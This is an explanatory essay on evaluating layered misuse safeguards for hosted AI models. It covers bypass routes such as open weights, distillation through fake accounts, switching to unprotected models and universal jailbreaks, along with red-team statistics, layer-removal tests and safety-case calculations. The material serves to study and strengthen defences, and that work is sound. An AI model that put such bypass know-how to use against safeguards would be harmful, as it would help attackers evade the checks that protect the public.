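A stack of safeguards protects only a hosted model. Anyone who has the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what it does, can run it without the surrounding checks, whether the developer published the weights or someone stole them. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so it still applies, but further training can undo it.

Distillation is a slower way around the defences. The copier never obtains the weights, but collects enough of the model's answers to train another model with some of the same abilities, and can then release it without adequate safeguards. Anthropic says this often happens on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses of copying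 its models. Linking accounts is useful even when no single answer is harmful, because it can stop someone from building an unprotected substitute.

Attackers who don't want to build a substitute can simply choose another model. Let h be an attacker's chance of completing a harmful project with an unprotected hosted model, s the chance with the same model behind its stack, and o the chance with the best unprotected alternative. If the attacker uses whichever option is better, the stack lowers the chance of success by

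h − max(s, o)

Suppose that h is 30%, s is 5% and o is 20%. The stack reduces the risk by 10 percentage points rather than 25, because the attacker switches to the alternative. Reducing s to zero would not prevent any more risk. The attacker might also use the hosted model for the innocent parts of the project and the alternative for the rest, in which case the stack would prevent less than 10 points.

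Anthropic's threat report is consistent with attackers switching models, but doesn't establish that they did. The misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Except for one case of distillation, none involved Fable or the Mythos class, which have stricter cyber safeguards. Attackers may have avoided the better-protected models, or tried them and failed. But Fable 5 only came out in June, so they had much less time to misuse it. The hacktivist with the stolen keys was already using several AI models together, and could probably have easily replaced one of them.

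The value of a stack therefore depends on how far open models lag behind the hosted one, and the size of that lag depends on how it is measured. An open model can be a year behind on a general test but only a month behind on the task an attacker cares about. A model that is far behind can also be good enough for a harmful project that needs only moderate capability. If such a model is already available to download, o is almost as high as h, and a hosted stack can do little about that project.

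Suppose open models catch up with a hosted model on some dangerous task after six months. The stack around the hosted model then delays access to that capability by six months. If the developer keeps releasing better models and the lag stays the same, the stacks around the newest ones continue to withhold the latest six months of progress. With a lag of two months, the same stacks would cost as much to run and turn away as many legitimate users, but would withhold a third as much progress.

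A six-month delay is useful if defenders use the time. OpenAI gives this as a reason for Daybreak. It says defenders have less and less time as cyber capabilities spread, and it wants to equip them before attackers can use those capabilities at scale. A software company that finds and fixes its own flaws during the delay is better protected even after attackers catch up. There are fewer such fixes in biology, because nobody can update everyone's immune system remotely, so a delay there is less useful unless people spend it preparing vaccines, tests and controls on materials.

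## What would show that a stack is safer than its parts

Whether a stack is worth having depends on who attacks it and what the alternative is. A testable claim therefore specifies a harm, the people who might attempt it, their access and the time they will spend. It states that, against these people, the stack leaves less risk than its strongest layer would alone, without placing an unacceptable burden on legitimate users.

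A claim that a stack is safer than its parts should specify the attacker, because different tests assume different attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares three testing methods. Automated tests are broad and repeatable, but they model the back-and-forth of real misuse poorly. Expert red-teaming simulates a skilled adversary. Human uplift trials measure what people can achieve with the model's help. A good result against an automated list of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the stack would stop a patient expert.

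A fair comparison should also allow the strongest single layer as many false alarms as the whole stack, because most layers catch more attacks if the developer accepts more false alarms. Karne's best pair of monitors lost most of its advantage over the best single monitor once the single monitor could raise as many false alarms as the pair.

A stack can be safer than any of its layers alone and still let too many attacks through. Another stack might be safe enough to release because one layer does nearly all the blocking, in which case the developer could drop the other layers and turn away fewer legitimate users.

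### Separate scores and shared misses

Testing layers separately gives the weakest evidence that a stack is safer than its parts. Such tests are easy to run and can reveal layers that do nothing. But if one layer misses 10% of harmful requests and a second misses 15%, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from zero, if they miss different requests, to 10%, if the second layer misses everything the first one does.

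Running both layers on the same requests shows where in that range the stack falls, as long as the model would answer those requests. This takes many requests, because shared misses are rare. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of 300 requests, and three requests get past both. The measured joint miss rate is 1%, which is the rate expected if the layers miss requests independently. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the true rate could be nearly three times the expected one.

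Anthropic's study of a probe and an external classifier comes closest to testing the claim directly, because it compared the combination with each part at the same refusal rate. But the attacks were fixed, so the result doesn't show how an attacker would have adapted to the combination.

### Removing layers from a running stack

In a layer-removal test, the developer switches off one layer, leaves the others running and repeats the attack. Any rise in the attack success rate measures how much that layer adds to the others. The result reflects whether layers duplicate or interfere with each other, which testing each layer alone would miss.

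Removing one layer at a time can mislead if two layers do the same job. Suppose a stack has two identical filters that miss the same 10% of harmful requests. Removing either one leaves the miss rate at 10%, so each looks useless, but removing both raises it to 100%. A developer should therefore remove layers in groups as well. Removing every layer except the strongest shows whether the full stack works better than that layer alone.

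In Alotaibi and Ahmed's research stack, removing the guard classifier raised the attack success rate from 2.3% to 57%, whereas removing the other six layers raised it only to 3.0%. The second comparison bears on whether the stack is safer than the guard classifier alone, but it rests on seven successes in 300 attempts compared with nine. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size would have required about 9,000 attempts against each version, even if every attempt were independent.

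The test needs more attempts as the stack gets better. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about ten times as many.

The attackers should also start a new search against each version of the stack. Replaying prompts developed against the full stack would show which layers catch those prompts, but not what an attacker could find with a layer removed.

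Seven layers can be combined in 127 ways, and a developer who tries many of them will find some that look good by luck. Alotaibi and Ahmed reduced this risk by recording their hypotheses and main comparisons before the first run. Kaur recommends that developers do the same for safety tests and decide in advance what result would lead them to release the model.

### Attacking the whole stack

The best evidence available before release comes from people who attack the whole stack and adapt as they go. For comparison, other people have to attack the strongest layer alone. Suppose a developer hires 20 equally skilled teams and gives each 40 hours. Ten teams attack the strongest layer and eight break it, while the other ten attack the full stack and three break it. If the extra layers made no difference, a gap at least this large in the stack's favour would occur only about 3.5% of the time. Twenty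 teams can therefore be enough to detect a large difference, though not a small one.

Sometimes nobody breaks the stack at all, and the developer has to decide what that proves. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 attempts, this falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. (A quick way to get this bound is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.)

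Red-team attempts are rarely independent, though. Suppose that the 3,000 attempts came from 30 people who made 100 each. One person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than 100 attempts by strangers. Kaur uses a standard correction

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's attempts. If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 attempts are worth about 275, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 30, and the bound is about 9.5%. Kaur warns that the correction is an approximation, and is stricter still about adaptive attackers. An expert who sends 100 prompts and bases each on the response to the last has run one trial, because the trial is the whole campaign.

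The bound also applies only to attackers like the ones in the test. If every tester is a programmer, a clean result doesn't bound the risk from a weakness that only a chemist would think of, however many attempts the programmers make. Kaur shows mathematically that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper bound on the harm rate under another unless we assume some link between them.

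### How to learn more from a failed attack

Counting campaigns instead of prompts leaves very few trials, but each can be strong evidence. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of weak stacks and 10% of strong ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a strong stack (90%) as against a weak one (10%), so a failure against a new stack multiplies the odds that the stack is strong by nine. Three independent campaigns that all fail multiply those odds by 729.

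Prompts from a fixed list are much less informative about rare harms. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This regulator needs evidence that shifts the odds a hundredfold towards safe. The regulator would need 92,097 prompts without a harmful answer to favour a harm rate of 0.005% over 0.01% that strongly.

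A red team with a high success rate can still reveal little about whether a stack is strong. A team that breaks 90% of weak stacks and 85% of strong ones will probably break a new stack, weak or strong. If it fails, the odds that the stack is strong rise only by a factor of 1.5, and raising them a hundredfold would take 12 failed campaigns.

To estimate how often a team breaks weak stacks, the developer needs a positive control, a system with a known weakness that the team should be able to exploit. Kaur says that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. A stack with an important layer removed could also serve as a control. If a team can't break even the weakened version, its failure against the full stack is weak evidence that the full stack is strong.

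### Discovery, reuse and repair

The success rate per attempt can be the wrong measure when one successful attack makes the next ones easy. Suppose two stacks each receive 1,000 harmful requests a day. Stack A lets through one attempt in 1,000, each time by an unrelated fluke. In testing, stack B let through one attempt in 100,000, but that one was a universal jailbreak. B's success rate per attempt is a hundred times lower than A's. In use, though, A gives about one harmful answer a day, while B could give hundreds a day once somebody publishes the jailbreak.

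Three other measurements describe B better: how long attackers take to find a universal jailbreak, how many people then use it, and how long the developer takes to notice and repair it. If attackers take an average of T days to find one, and the developer then takes R days to close it, the stack is open for a share of the time equal to

R / (T + R)

With T at 90 days and R at 10, the stack is open 10% of the time. A new layer that doubled T to 180 days would cut this to about 5.3%. Halving R to five days would have the same effect, and might turn away fewer legitimate users than adding a layer.

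A red team can estimate T only roughly. Anthropic's 1,736-hour campaign against its production classifiers found no universal jailbreak. If the rate of discovery is constant, this puts the 95% lower bound on the average search time at about 580 hours. A thousand people who each searched for an hour a day would together pass that on the first day. The comparison is pessimistic, because most members of the public are less skilled than paid testers and would repeat each other's work. But it does show that even a long red-team campaign can be very short compared with the total time people spend searching after release.

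### Records from real use

Only records from real use provide evidence about actual attackers. They also show how people behave when nobody is paying them to find weaknesses, and how long repairs take. But the developer can record only the misuse it detects.

Two detectors can be used to estimate how many misusers both miss. Suppose that automated monitoring finds 60 misusers and human investigators independently find 50, with 30 people on both lists. The investigators found 30 of monitoring's 60, so they seem to find about half of all misusers. Since they found 50, this suggests a total of about 100, of whom about 20 escaped both methods. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. If the two methods tend to miss the same people, the estimate is too low, so correlated failure also makes it harder to tell how much misuse is going on.

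A developer can also run a new layer on real traffic without letting it block anything. The layer records what it would have blocked, and reviewers check whether it found misuse that the existing layers missed. The developer can also estimate false alarms before they affect users. The trial is less informative about attackers, because they have no reason to adapt to a layer that doesn't affect them.

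Privacy arrangements limit these records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes a planned system for API customers with zero data retention. It would look for patterns across their requests and send OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of activity. OpenAI could count the signals but would often need the customer's help to identify false alarms.

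### From red-team hours to expected harm

Whether a stack that takes 40 hours to break is safe enough depends on how many people would spend 40 hours and what they could do afterwards. A safety case explains how the time needed to break the stack relates to the risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to help with the harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that it is and argues that the safeguards keep the risk low.

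Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical developer. The work was a collaboration that included the UK AI Security Institute. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts choose a path to large-scale harm and write a representative set of requests that someone on that path would make.
2. A red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model) and plots the requests fulfilled against the time each tester spent.
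3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this time to the first team's results.
4. A mathematical model converts the time into expected harm per year.
5. The developer releases the assistant only if the added harm is below a threshold set in advance, and keeps testing after release.

The conversion in step 4 assumes that safeguards reduce harm by costing attackers time. If an attacker makes Q requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. Then

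p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where p(t) is the chance of success after t days. In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The harm depends on how many attackers give up first.

Suppose a project takes 20 days, at five requests a day, and then has a 1% chance of success. Fifty people a year make a serious attempt, and 25 of them would persist for 20 days. For simplicity, assume that nobody who stops earlier succeeds. With an unprotected model, the expected number of successes is 0.25 a year. If evading the stack adds 40 days, the project takes 60 days, only five people persist, and the expected number falls to 0.05. Without any AI model, perhaps the project would take 100 days and one person would persist, which gives 0.01. The protected model thus adds 0.04 expected successes a year, compared with 0.24 for the unprotected one. Multiplying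 the added successes by the expected damage per success gives the expected added damage per year, which can be compared with the threshold.

We can use the same model to test whether the stack is safer than its strongest layer alone. Suppose that layer would add 30 days, bringing the total to 50, and that six people would persist that long. The expected number of successes would be 0.06 a year, so the other layers prevent 0.01 a year. Ten extra days would prevent many more successes if they came when many people were about to give up. A layer's value therefore depends on attackers' patience as well as on its miss rate.

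The baseline without AI also matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely measure what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. Without that measurement, a developer can show that the model gave harmful answers but not that those answers added to the risk.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes about three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still need time to finish their projects. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which would be soon enough. They say the one-month period is arbitrary.

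### How far to trust the calculation

A safety case like this can be precise without being accurate. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt a rare harm or how long they persist, and much of the argument relies on expert judgement. If ten of the 50 people in the example were willing to persist for 60 days rather than five, the expected number of successes would double with the same safeguards.

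Clymer and colleagues try to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it. Their red team should be more skilled than the attackers it represents, should earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards, and should own no shares in the developer. It can start with the easiest requests, although a real attacker would have to make them in the order the project requires. They admit that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. Too much caution can also do harm, because developers could start to ignore estimates that are always alarming, or restrict useful models needlessly.

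Some assumptions are hard to make conservative. The model fixes the number of attempts per year, but a capable assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't apply to a well-funded criminal group. It also assumes that a serious attempt takes at least two weeks. Clymer and colleagues leave faster harms as an open problem. These include many cyberattacks, since a criminal can steal a company's data within hours of getting in.

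Testing bans separately could make a stack look safer than it is, as happened when Alotaibi and Ahmed combined separate measurements of their own stack. Clymer and colleagues test bans separately because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. They reduce the risk of error by telling testers when they would have been banned, so the number of bans still depends on how the testers attack the other layers. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how long a real criminal, who can use illegal methods, needs to get a new account.

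Despite these problems, the calculation is useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether a stack is safe may find that they agree about the red-teaming and differ only on how patient attackers are, which more red-teaming would not settle.

### Official guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, gives developers a more general procedure. They should state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan to reassess them regularly, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan justify release. The institute recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or assess it, and that developers publish their justification, with redactions if necessary.

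The guidance sorts safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards stop someone who has access to the model from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers away from the model, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. Including maintenance makes sense because a test on release day is weak evidence about a stack that attackers have since studied for six months.

The guidance allows developers to red-team individual components as well as the complete system. They assess whether the safeguards meet a requirement, but don't have to compare the stack with its strongest layer. A developer could therefore follow all five steps and never find out that half the layers were useless. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that measurements can guide a decision only if somebody has set thresholds for them, and presents the example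 safety case as one way to do that.

In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* was in its second public draft in January 2025. Some more recent work on safety cases deals with training runs, where the main concern is what the model itself might do rather than how people might misuse it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for these runs in September 2026. The company called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

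### What developers publish

Developers publish more about individual layers and whole systems than about what each layer adds. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards and outside testers tested it with them, but the two sets of tests used different requests, so the difference between their results doesn't measure what the safeguards add. The four outside red-teaming organisations found no qualifying jailbreak, but nobody can calculate even a rough bound from that result without knowing how many hours they spent.

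Anthropic's research papers provide more of the necessary evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report the number of queries, the vulnerabilities found, the computing required and the refusal rate for each of four systems, and the hours spent on the newest. But the systems differ in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of removing a single layer. Anthropic has been less informative since then. It gave no miss rates for Fable 5's loosened biology safeguards and no repair times in its September threat report.

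The gaps extend beyond these two companies' latest models. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None reported how closely related the attempts were. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so the share of harmful responses, which is what users would experience, is unknown.

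It is also unclear how much risk a developer will accept. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", which leaves the threshold to judgement. OpenAI says it produces Safeguards Reports on how it verifies its protections, and that an internal advisory group reviews them before making a recommendation. In November 2026, it said it had also introduced safety cases. Outsiders cannot check an internal report, although it can improve the company's decision.

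Continuous testing by the public is also limited. Clymer and colleagues suggest an open bounty for jailbreaks as one way to keep measuring risk after release. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, although the company periodically runs private campaigns for particular harms, such as biological risks. Private campaigns prevent working jailbreaks from circulating, but they may involve fewer people than an attacker community would.

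Developers have good reason to withhold details that could help people exploit a weakness, but most of the missing numbers wouldn't reveal how to carry out an attack. A developer could report how many independent teams attacked the full stack, the strongest layer alone and the unprotected model, how long each team took to succeed, and how many legitimate requests each version refused. Kaur similarly argues that laboratories could complete a reporting template for a clean red-team result mostly by publishing what they already have.

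The figures would also have to apply to the stack that customers use. The UK AI Security Institute's six-hour result for GPT-5.5, for example, applies to safeguards that OpenAI later changed.
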